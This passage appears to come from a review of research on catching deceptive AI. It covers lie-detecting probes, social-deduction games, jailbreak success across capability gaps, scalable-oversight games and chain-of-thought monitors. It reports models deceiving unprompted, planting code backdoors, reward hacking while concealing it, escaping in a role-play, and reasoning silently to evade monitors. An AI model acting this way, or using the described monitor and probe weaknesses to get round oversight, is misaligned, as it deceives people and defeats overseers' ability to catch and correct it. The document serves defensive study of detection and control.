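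The figures in the paper's table of individual judgments are at least consistent with each other. Players flagged 57% of the statements that the speaker had called deceptive and 44% of those the speaker had called honest. About 77% of their accusations were correct, but flagging every statement would have been correct 72% of the time. The doctor, an honest player who secretly protects someone each night, drew more suspicion on average than the werewolves did.

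In most of these games, a false accusation loses the honest side a vote. *Four Bridges*, a game by Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), measures a different harm, players ignoring a true warning. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one deadly. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents who share one get 1 point each, and a larger group gets nothing. An agent in the deadly room loses a point. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information.

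Across eight frontier models, the informed agent deceived in 73% of 392 runs, although nobody told it to. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly to include staying silent while another agent heads for the deadly room.

In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, about half of the other agents voiced doubts about its warning. Of those who did, 44% entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those who did not. Even when the informed agent plainly named the deadly room, at least one agent entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% of all other runs. The agents chose whether to doubt, so the higher rate among doubters doesn't prove that doubt caused the bad choices. But Casey and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that a proposed plan had already assigned the doubters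 to the deadly room. Few agents were in that position when the warning came, and they were less skeptical than the rest.

The doubts were reasonable, because an agent that wanted a food room to itself could call that room deadly, and the listeners had no reason to think anyone knew the truth. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew, without saying which one, doubts became less common. The share of honest runs in which somebody entered the deadly room fell from 88% to 0.4%. The listeners were the same models as before, so this one fact about the situation helped them more than any difference in ability between the models.

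That fact also changed how the informed agents behaved. Six of the eight models mostly stopped deceiving, perhaps because the others now pressed them to speak up. But the number of runs with outright lies rose from 1 to 42, and in nearly all of those runs the informed agent denied knowing anything.

How an agent phrased its warning may also matter. Casey and colleagues tried two methods of making an open model more honest, and both made it warn the others in nearly every run. One version wrote long warnings, and 4% of its listeners voiced doubts, compared with 37% for the other version, which wrote one-line warnings.

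### Probes that read the liar's activations

Other players see only what a liar says and does, whereas a probe, like those in Anthropic's jailbreak filter, reads the lying model's activations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe on the activations Phi-4 produced while processing examples of honest and dishonest behavior from outside the game, then tested the probe on Phi-4's play in Among Us.

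The probe detected deception in players' speech with an AUROC of 0.98, even without access to the model's written reasoning. Across all actions, 77% of which were not speech, its AUROC was only 0.65 without the reasoning and 0.95 with it. The probe was therefore poor at detecting silent deception, such as a faked task, unless the model had written down its plan.

The probe had an unfair advantage over the other players. An impostor's instructions state its role, and its activations can carry that information whenever it speaks. Because the deception labels closely matched the roles, the probe may have detected impostors rather than lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility, and they also found that the probe reacted to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

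A harder test uses models that learned to lie in training and are not told to lie in the conversation. Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 such models at Britain's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026). One acted on a hidden belief that the user was a woman, for example by choosing feminine word endings in a French translation, but denied knowing the user's gender. The table gives the median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly judged honest. Guessing scores 0.5.

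| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the collapse comes from thresholds that no longer fit. The AUROC of the probe in the first row fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. A model that read the liar's chain of thought, the reasoning the liar writes before answering, reached an AUROC of 0.82. That figure overstates the model's ability because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

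The way a threshold was set had also inflated an earlier result. A well-known 2025 study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of harmless text, but the figure fell to 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues corrected how the published code set the threshold. More encouragingly, they found that all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, across 31 open models that lied when instructed to.

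### Better training for probes

Later in 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues) showed that probes can do much better with more data and a more elaborate design. The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts the model's knowledge. Some of the transcripts come from games of Among Us. Several of the probes combine activations from many layers and words, while simpler probes use a single point.

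They first tested the probes on AI agents that carried out a hidden task alongside a user's job. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, then compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no" answers. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and programming jobs, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best model that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps. There, on the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the open model Kimi K3 did as a monitor. The probe also cost far less to run. However, Kimi K3 could not see the agent's reasoning, which would probably have helped it.

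Another test used lies that no reader could detect from the words. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal in structurally identical transcripts, but only one had it. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran this kind of test on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The earlier probes had therefore missed a signal present in most of these models. But asking a model whether it had lied, and measuring the probability it gave to admitting it, worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

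A probe can find a falsehood only if the model represents it as false at that moment. One of the eight models steered business customers toward a fictional cloud company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers while flagging 2% of honest ones. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe caught only 2% of the denials. The model behaved normally toward free users, so it may not have "believed" it had the goal in that setting.

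All of this requires access that a player in a game never has. Whoever runs the probe needs the model's activations, which means holding its weights or running it, and must train a separate probe for each model. They also need control over the conversation to insert the follow-up question. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet can do none of this and depends on the developer. The probe's advantage over the players therefore comes from this access, not from better judgment.

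It is unknown how long the advantage would last against a model that had learned to evade probes. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the detectors, but they call doing so an important next step.

Probes trained on false statements may also miss deception that involves no false statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues target only statements the model believes are false, which excludes true statements that mislead. In the basic version of Four Bridges, nearly all the deceptive agents either proposed the deadly room to someone else or let others walk into it. Casey and colleagues classified only one of the 392 informed agents as having made a false statement about a room's safety or about what the agent itself knew.

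## How a capability gap changes the odds of detection

Most of the games in the previous section either used one model for every player or mixed models at random, so they don't show what happens when a weak model has to catch a strong one. Companies face this situation when they use a cheap model to check an expensive one. Two studies from 2025 varied the strength of both sides. In one, models tried to jailbreak each other. In the other, they played games in which one side oversaw the other, which tried to avoid detection.

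### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. Each attacker tried to get its target to comply with 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. The *attack success rate* is the share of requests for which a separate grading model judged at least one attempt successful. Models with safety training often refuse to attack others, so the team first removed that training from the 22 attackers but left it in place in the 29 targets.

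The team measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success across all targets rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and fell rapidly above that score.

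A deployed model can become less safe without changing if someone releases a stronger open model that can attack it. Similarly, if testers who are weaker than the target find no jailbreak, their failure gives little evidence about what a stronger attacker would find.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that an attacker's exam scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted its success better than its scores in scientific and technical ones. They speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion. The evidence for this is weak, because capable models score higher in nearly every subject and all the correlations were high.

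A side experiment bears more directly on detection. During an attack, one model writes the attempts and another grades them. More capable models were better graders, meaning their scores agreed more closely with the neutral grading model's. But when the team kept the attacker fixed and gave it a better grader, its success over all 25 attempts barely changed. The better grader only helped it choose which single attempt to rely on. An attacker who can send every attempt therefore needs little skill at telling good attempts from bad, a skill a detector depends on entirely.

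### The S-shaped curve

To describe how success depends on the gap between two models, the team first converted percentages to *logits*:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit of 50% is 0, that of 73% is about 1, and that of 90% is about 2.2. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 89% to 99% counts as more progress than going from 20% to 30%. The capability gap is the logit of the attacker's exam score minus the logit of the target's, and it is negative when the target is more capable. For each target, the team then fitted a straight line:

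logit(success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*.

Here *k* sets how quickly success changes with the gap, and *b* sets how often an equally capable attacker succeeds. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. The success rate is close to zero when the attacker is far behind, close to 100% when far ahead, and changes fastest in between.

The next table applies the fitted values to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and exam scores between 40% and 45%. For a target that scores 42%, the three columns correspond to attackers that score about 21%, 42% and 54%.

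| Target | Weaker attacker (gap −1) | Equal attacker (gap 0) | Stronger attacker (gap +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 39% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 14% | 24% |

The capability gap affects attack success for every target, but success also depends on which model is attacked. An equally capable attacker succeeds 14% of the time against one of these models and 94% against another, although the two are about the same size and score within five points of each other. An operator therefore can't tell how safe a model is from the capability gap alone.

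The curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted success rates against reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which were more capable than any attacker in the study. When the attacker was far behind, with a gap below −3.5, its success rate never exceeded 20%. A gap that wide separates, for example, an attacker that scores 15% from a target that scores 85%. Attackers succeeded more often on a second set of requests, about catastrophic harms, but the curves had the same shape.

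Other studies disagree on whether larger models are harder to jailbreak. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which larger models were harder to attack after training on human feedback, another in which larger models took fewer examples to jailbreak, and a third that found no relation to size within model families. These studies looked at size, which is not the same as exam score, and used different attacks. Their disagreement is still a reason to treat the S-shaped curve as a description of only the models and attacks that Panfilov and colleagues tested.

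### Refusing an attack and recognizing it

The three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B, the earliest Llama models in the study, resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Even much stronger attackers had trouble with them. Meta's later releases followed the general trend, as the table shows for Llama-3.1-8B.

Panfilov and colleagues attribute the exceptions to safety training. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Meta appears to have trained Llama-3-8B against attacks. Heavy safety training can protect a model from more capable attackers.

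It is less clear that these models were better at *detecting* attacks. A target resists a jailbreak by refusing, which depends on both whether it recognizes the request as harmful and how willing it is to refuse. A model may recognize an attack and comply anyway, as Chen and colleagues found with planted instructions. It may also refuse without recognizing the attack, if it turns down every request that sounds dangerous.

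The study counted successful attacks but not refusals of harmless requests, so it cannot distinguish targets that recognize attacks from targets that refuse indiscriminately. Attacks on very weak targets may also fail simply because those models cannot write a useful harmful answer.

The targets in this study also had to defend themselves, but an operator can add a separate model whose only job is to recognize the attack. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a model observes a conversation between a user and an AI system that is trying to persuade the user in pursuit of a hidden goal. The observer can advise the user privately but can't block messages. The persuader succeeded significantly less often, even when the observer was an ordinary model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

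### The forecast for human testers

Companies still rely on people to look for jailbreaks, so Panfilov and colleagues used their curves to predict how human testers will do against future models. They treated a human tester as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8% and used a median curve (*k* = 1.73, *b* = −0.79) that leaves out the four exceptional Llama models. They forecast that human testers will become steadily less successful as models overtake them.

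Any curve on which success rises with the gap would give a forecast in the same direction, but the numbers are much less certain. A *b* of −0.79 means that a person would succeed 31% of the time against an equally capable model. That value is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of fitted values, in which the median *b* for the non-exceptional targets is about 1.2. With 1.2, the person would succeed 77% of the time. Against a model that scores 95%, the person would succeed 11% of the time with a *b* of −0.79 and 47% with 1.2.

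Exam scores are also a poor measure of how well a person can attack a model. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and can reuse a trick that worked on one request for the next, while the attacking models in their study could not. They found that better attack methods still work at larger capability gaps, so a new method could raise human success again. Someone could also train a weak model specifically to attack, and its exam score would then understate its attacking skill. So far, though, models trained to jailbreak one target have often done poorly against newer targets.

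### Rating models as overseers and adversaries

Jailbreaks test whether a stronger target can withstand a weaker attacker. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which a weaker model must supervise a stronger one. It treats supervision as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an adversary, called Houdini. Up to 14 models played both roles in each of four games, against every other model and against themselves.

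Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary, on the same scale as the Among Us ratings. Its general ability was its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The team then asked how much a model's rating in a game rises for each additional point of general rating. They expected three stretches:

- *Too weak to play.* Below some general rating g₁, the game rating stays at a low level E₁. A toddler who cannot make a legal chess move does not play better for being slightly brighter.
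- *Ability pays off.* Between g₁ and a higher rating g₂, the game rating is E₁ + α × (g − g₁), where g is the model's general rating and α is the slope.
- *Nothing left to gain.* Above g₂, the game rating stays flat. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

Suppose a game has g₁ = 1100, g₂ = 1300 and a slope of 0.5. Models with general ratings of 1000 and 1100 play equally badly. Compared with them, a model rated 1200 is 50 points better at the game, and models rated 1300 and 1400 are both 100 points better.

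Engels and colleagues tested this model on a counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the ratings showed all three stretches. The weakest language models often broke the rules, the middle ones improved steadily, and the strongest had found the winning strategy.

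### What the four games rewarded

For the oversight games, the team used only as many of the three stretches as the data supported. The slopes differed a lot between games.

| Game | Overseer's rating | Adversary's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply, with more scatter |

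In *Mafia*, one model played all five villagers and another played the single mafia member. Models with greater general ability did better on both sides, but the gain was larger for the villagers.

In *Debate*, two debaters argued opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and the overseer judged who was right without seeing the source text. More capable judges were right more often, but more capable debaters did not fool judges more often. The adversary model argued both sides, so any gain in its persuasiveness helped the true answer as much as the false one. The result is encouraging for people who can have two models argue against each other, but it provides little evidence about how well a judge would catch a single dishonest model.

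In *Backdoor Code*, the adversary modified a correct program so that it failed on one chosen input but passed all the other tests. The overseer then judged whether the program contained a backdoor. An adversary that could not produce a working backdoor within five tries lost automatically. According to the team's summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, overseers had higher ratings than adversaries throughout the tested range. But adversaries' ratings rose much more with general ability, so a future model might be better at planting backdoors than at finding them.

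The steep slope is less alarming than it looks because it came from better programming. Stronger adversaries produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than weaker adversaries' were. For instance, suppose 30% of working backdoors escape the overseer. A weak adversary that produces a working backdoor for 10% of programs wins 3% of its games, and a strong one that does so for 40% wins 12%. The win rate quadruples even though the backdoors are no harder to detect. In this example, better programming could never raise the win rate above 30%.

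*Wargames* is a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from the company that built it and a monitor tries to stop it. Each month, both submit a list of actions, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, acts as narrator and decides what happens. In one game, the narrator introduced a sympathetic researcher, who smuggled the AI system out on a hard drive. The overseers' slope was steeper here, as in Mafia, but success depends on plans that the narrator finds convincing and has little to do with detection. The team also changed the rules several times to make escape harder.

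### Why Mafia and Among Us point in opposite directions

In Mafia, then, general ability helped detection more than deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded the opposite from Among Us, where reasoning models had a large lead as impostors but no similar lead as crewmates. Both results could be correct, because the studies differ in at least three relevant ways.

One difference between the games is how the honest side wins. Villagers in Mafia can win only by voting out the mafia member, so any improvement in their judgment affects their rating. Crewmates in Among Us can also win by finishing their tasks, so better judgment may hardly change their rating.

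The teams also differ. In the main Among Us experiment, teammates were chosen at random, which diluted the effect of a good detector. In Mafia, all five villagers were the same model, so a better model improved every vote at once. Voting can magnify that improvement. Suppose two suspects remain and five villagers vote independently. If each villager's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the majority's accuracy rises from 50% to 68%. The lone mafia member doesn't benefit from voting in this way. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it could make the villagers' slope steeper than that of any single villager's judgment.

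Finally, the two studies compared different models. None of the 14 models in the Mafia experiment was a reasoning model, while the gap in Among Us appeared mainly between reasoning models and the rest. Both results could be true if general ability helps detection more than deception and reasoning training does the reverse.

The Mafia result seems to be the better evidence about detection, because villagers can win only by identifying the mafia. But it comes from one version of the game, and Engels and colleagues warn that a second mafia member or additional roles could change the slopes. A better comparison would have the same models play both games and record how often each player votes for a guilty player instead of which side wins.

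### A steep slope and a weak overseer

Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which the overseer's slope is steep and the adversary's is shallow, so that oversight improves as models do. This is good advice for someone who can upgrade the overseer whenever the model it watches improves. But a steep slope also makes a weak overseer much worse than a strong one, which is a disadvantage for anyone who has to rely on a weak overseer.

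Suppose an overseer wins half its games against an equally capable adversary, and the operator replaces it with one whose general rating is 400 points lower. If the overseer's slope is 1, the replacement is 400 points worse at the game and wins 9% of the time. If the slope is 0.25, it is 100 points worse and wins 36% of the time.

Whether Mafia or Backdoor Code is better for the overseer therefore depends on whether both sides advance together or the overseer falls behind. In Mafia, detection improves faster than deception when both sides advance together, but a villager team that falls behind becomes much worse at detection. In Backdoor Code, more capable overseers do only slightly better, which Engels and colleagues find concerning. But this also means the cheapest models tested were nearly as good at spotting backdoors as the most expensive ones. A company that wants a cheap code checker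 would prefer the Backdoor Code result, as long as stronger adversaries do not learn to hide their backdoors better.

### Oversight in steps

An operator could try to cross a large capability gap in several small steps. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model counts as trusted and checks the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Each step is more likely to succeed because its gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

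When both slopes are 1 and the steps are equal in size, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is

P(*n*) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/*n*)/400))^(−*n*).

G is the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final adversary, and D is the final adversary's lead over the first overseer in the game itself. The formula is the standard Elo prediction for a single step, raised to the power *n*.

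Suppose the adversary is 400 points ahead of the overseer both in general rating and in the game, and that the two would be evenly matched if their general ratings were equal. In a single step, the overseer wins 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%, of the time. With one model halfway between them, each overseer is 200 points behind and wins 24.0% of the time. Both have to win, so the extra step lowers the chance of success to 0.24 × 0.24, or 5.8%.

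If the game favors the overseer by 400 points at equal general ratings, the first overseer and the final adversary are evenly matched in the game despite the same general gap. A single step then succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76.0% of the time, so both win 57.7% of the time. Adding a third step raises the chance of success at each step to 82.3%, but the chance that all three succeed falls to 55.7%.

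| Steps | Adversary 400 points ahead in the game | Both level in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |

Small steps therefore help only if the game favors the overseer. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when equally capable players each win half the time. By this formula, at a gap of 400 points, a second step helps only if an overseer would beat an equally capable adversary more than about 73% of the time. In games that strongly favor the overseer, the best number of steps for a gap of G points approaches G × ln(10)/400, which is 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

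### Estimates for a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues then replaced the slopes of 1 with those they had measured, and chose the best number of steps for each game. At a general gap of about 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. According to the team's summary, success falls to nearly zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, although they expect in the paper that Debate will level off at around 50%.

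These figures are extrapolations. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range and that more ability keeps helping both sides. The strongest player was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

The assumption is especially doubtful for Backdoor Code. For a single step to succeed only 10% of the time, the adversary would have to win 90% of its games, which requires at least 90% of its working backdoors to escape detection. But in the experiment, the share that escaped did not rise with the adversary's ability. The estimate therefore understates the overseer's chance of success, unless that share was already very high or starts to rise at larger capability gaps.

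Other assumptions may make the estimates too optimistic. The team played only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If two related models share a flaw, both could miss it. The team also prompted the adversaries to deceive, and a model that had learned deception in training might be better at it. On the other hand, the team considered only steps of equal size, and unequal steps might succeed more often.

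The largest assumption is that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. In Mafia, the overseer wins when the villagers identify a liar, which is a reason not to make that player the next overseer. A chain of oversight also needs a step in which someone uses what the overseer found to make the stronger model honest, and none of the four games tests whether that works.

Engels and colleagues point out that the risk accumulates if developers have to repeat the whole process at regular intervals and one failure means a permanent loss of control. A process that succeeded 90% of the time, far above any of their estimates, would be more likely than not to fail at least once in seven rounds.

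## Weaker monitors that read a stronger model's work

A company that uses a cheap model to check an expensive one usually gives the cheap model a transcript of the expensive model's work and asks whether anything looks wrong, rather than having the two play games against each other. The monitor is less capable than the model it checks, but it may have very good evidence, because many strong models write out their reasoning before they act.

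### What the monitor reads

Many of these monitors are ordinary language models with a prompt that describes the misconduct to look for. The monitor reads the transcript and returns a score or verdict, and the operator decides which results block an action or alert a person. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used monitors to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Their prompt listed six questions, such as whether the answer followed from valid reasoning and whether the model had used information from outside the problem. The monitor wrote a short analysis, then chose one of three verdicts: genuine, hacking or unclear.

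How hard it is for a weaker model to monitor a stronger one depends on what the monitor can see. Suppose a programming agent has to fix a function that converts dates, but writes code that works only for the three dates in the test.

| The monitor reads | What it might find | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Three dates written into the code, which could also be a clumsy but honest repair | Enough skill to judge the code |
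| Actions and chain of thought | A remark that the test covers only three dates | Reasoning that is readable and reflects what the model is doing |
| Internal activations | A pattern typical of cheating, even if the model wrote nothing about it | Access to the model's internals and a tool made for that model |

A weak monitor does worst when it sees only a stronger model's actions, because it has to judge work it may not be able to do itself. It needs much less skill to understand an admission in plain English in the model's reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a weaker model read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of cheating on coding tasks. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, this worked better than monitoring outcomes alone. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training a model against such a monitor can make its reasoning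 less informative.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to publish the *uplift*, which is the benefit a monitor gets from seeing a model's reasoning. If a monitor catches 50 of 100 harmful acts from the actions alone and 80 when it also reads the reasoning, at the same false positive rate, the uplift is 30 percentage points. A low uplift can mean that the reasoning has become uninformative or that monitors have become better at judging actions.

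More evidence can also mislead a monitor. A model may write a biased justification for a harmful act, and the monitor may accept it even if the model was not trying to deceive anyone. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend testing monitors on such cases too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to the reasoning, but they use different tasks and measures, so their results are not directly comparable.

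### Larger monitors and stronger cheaters

Wang and colleagues wanted to create models that cheat without admitting it, so they trained small open models on math problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's identification number. In the other, the automatic grader accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit both loopholes despite instructions not to cheat, and their written reasoning still looked like ordinary work. One model calculated an answer that differed from the one in the prompt, then "corrected" it to match.

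The team could identify the cheating without relying on anyone's reading of the transcript. For the first loophole, they replaced the disguised answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. For the second, they removed the loophole and graded the answers again.

They then tested monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on eight cheating models, four for each loophole. Larger monitors did better in every case, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was only slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the higher quality of the models' written reasoning. In one of the team's mathematics tests, the monitor had relied mostly on logical errors as a sign of cheating. Such a monitor detects carelessness more than dishonesty, and more capable models make fewer careless errors.

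The cheating models were much smaller than the largest monitors, so this experiment did not test a weak monitor on a strong model. The result is still discouraging, because the monitors struggled even when they were larger than the cheating models. If both trends continue, a monitor weaker than the cheater would do worse.

Whether the monitor caught the cheating also depended on the kind of cheating. Copying a number or adding a minus sign takes no reasoning, so the model had nothing to write down. When the hint was a calculation such as "3×3+3" instead of a plain "12", the model had to work out the answer in its chain of thought, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch the cheating. This is encouraging for monitoring complicated sabotage, which presumably takes some planning, as long as the model needs to do that planning in writing.

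### How early a model can answer

Wang and colleagues also developed a method, called TRACE, that doesn't require a monitor to understand the reasoning. It relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than solving the problem. A model that cheats can therefore give a passing answer long before its written reasoning is complete. The method has four steps:

1. Cut off the model's chain of thought at several points.
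2. Make the model answer immediately at each point, several times if necessary.
3. Measure how much of the reward these early answers would earn on average.
4. Plot this reward against the share of the reasoning used, and take the area under the curve as the score.

In this invented example, the average of the five values stands in for the area:

| Share of the reasoning used | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
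|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution: early answers that pass | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 36% |
| Cheating solution: early answers that pass | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The threshold is the model's average score before training, when Wang and colleagues assume it has not yet learned to cheat. In a test with one small model and the answer hidden in the prompt, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the 72-billion-parameter monitor. On programming problems, TRACE reached 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. The prompt for those problems openly gave the solution and asked the model to admit using it, but the model usually presented the copied code as its own.

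TRACE can also help people find a loophole they don't know about. When the team sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and had a language model compare the groups, the model correctly identified the disguised answers. It could not when the groups were based on the ordinary monitor's verdicts.

This approach partly avoids the capability gap, because the operator measures the strong model's behavior instead of asking a weaker model to judge it. But the operator must be able to interrupt the model and have a grader for its early answers. Those conditions are common in training but less common when an agent does open-ended work for a customer. Easy problems also cause false alarms, since a model may know the answer immediately and keep writing anyway. If the model could already cheat before training, the threshold will be too high.

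### Monitors that don't know what to look for

Monitors can also miss evidence they are able to understand. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors and varied how clearly the evidence revealed the answer. With no evidence, the models could only guess. The clearest evidence was a simple mismatch between types of data, which a 20-line program could use to classify every case correctly. Given that evidence, the nine models averaged only 60.9% and the best reached 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

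When the researchers told the same models what to compare, the models reached 99.7% in one test and 100% in another. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from not knowing which comparison to make, though the paper does not explain 16.2 percentage points of it. More capable models did not have a noticeably smaller shortfall, but a sample of nine models is too small to reveal anything but a strong relationship.

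A weaker monitor with the right instructions may therefore do better than a more capable one without them. But someone has to know the right instructions in advance, and the stronger model being monitored might choose a form of sabotage that nobody has thought to describe.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates two sources of error in a monitor. The *information gap* arises when the monitor misjudges how the watched model's reasoning leads to its outputs, and reducing it requires a monitor that better predicts that particular model. The *elicitation gap* arises when the monitor fails to turn what it has read into the correct judgment. More computation, a more capable monitor or a better prompt can reduce this gap.

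A model that monitors itself has no information gap. The paper uses this to explain why, in earlier work, a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning was its own best monitor. But as with self-critique, such a monitor may share the aims of the model it watches. The operator must therefore choose between a weaker monitor that may misread the reasoning and an equally strong one that may not report what it finds.

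### Reasoning that reveals less

Some recent models put less of their thinking into writing. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" from its earlier models in how well monitors could use the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model could also do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

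This weakens the encouraging result about complicated cheating. Wang and colleagues' monitor could catch a model that had to calculate the hidden answer in writing, but a model that calculates it silently leaves no such evidence. As silent reasoning improves, models can carry out more elaborate misconduct without revealing it in writing.

A model's design, as well as its size, may let it do more reasoning between written words. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, which allows this, although OpenAI has not fully confirmed the reports. The reasoning that models do write down can also become harder to read. When OpenAI published examples of its agents' reasoning from one case of misconduct, it added plain-language interpretations, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

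Models may also be able to change their written reasoning deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought substantially better than its two predecessors, and Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning. A monitor's good results are less reassuring if the model could have changed the reasoning that the monitor read, though a model with this ability won't necessarily use it to deceive.

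Training can make a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor, and not only by making it longer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) compared a model before and after such training. To control for length, one comparison on a set of programming problems included only reasoning of 61 to 150 tokens. The monitor caught 13 of 627 cases (2.1%) before the training and 248 of 776 (32.0%) after it, so it still missed about two thirds. Monitoring also improved in all six length-matched comparisons on other tests.

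### A strong monitor trained by a weak one

Another possibility is to use a weak model to train a strong monitor. The idea goes back to Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some labels will be wrong.
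2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure, *performance gap recovered*, is the share of the possible improvement over the weak teacher that the strong student achieves despite training on the teacher's flawed labels. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover 0%. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the share is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50%.

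| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but up to more than 40% when the capability gap was small |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students almost always did better than their teachers, but the results were weakest for judging a chatbot's answers, the task closest to monitoring.

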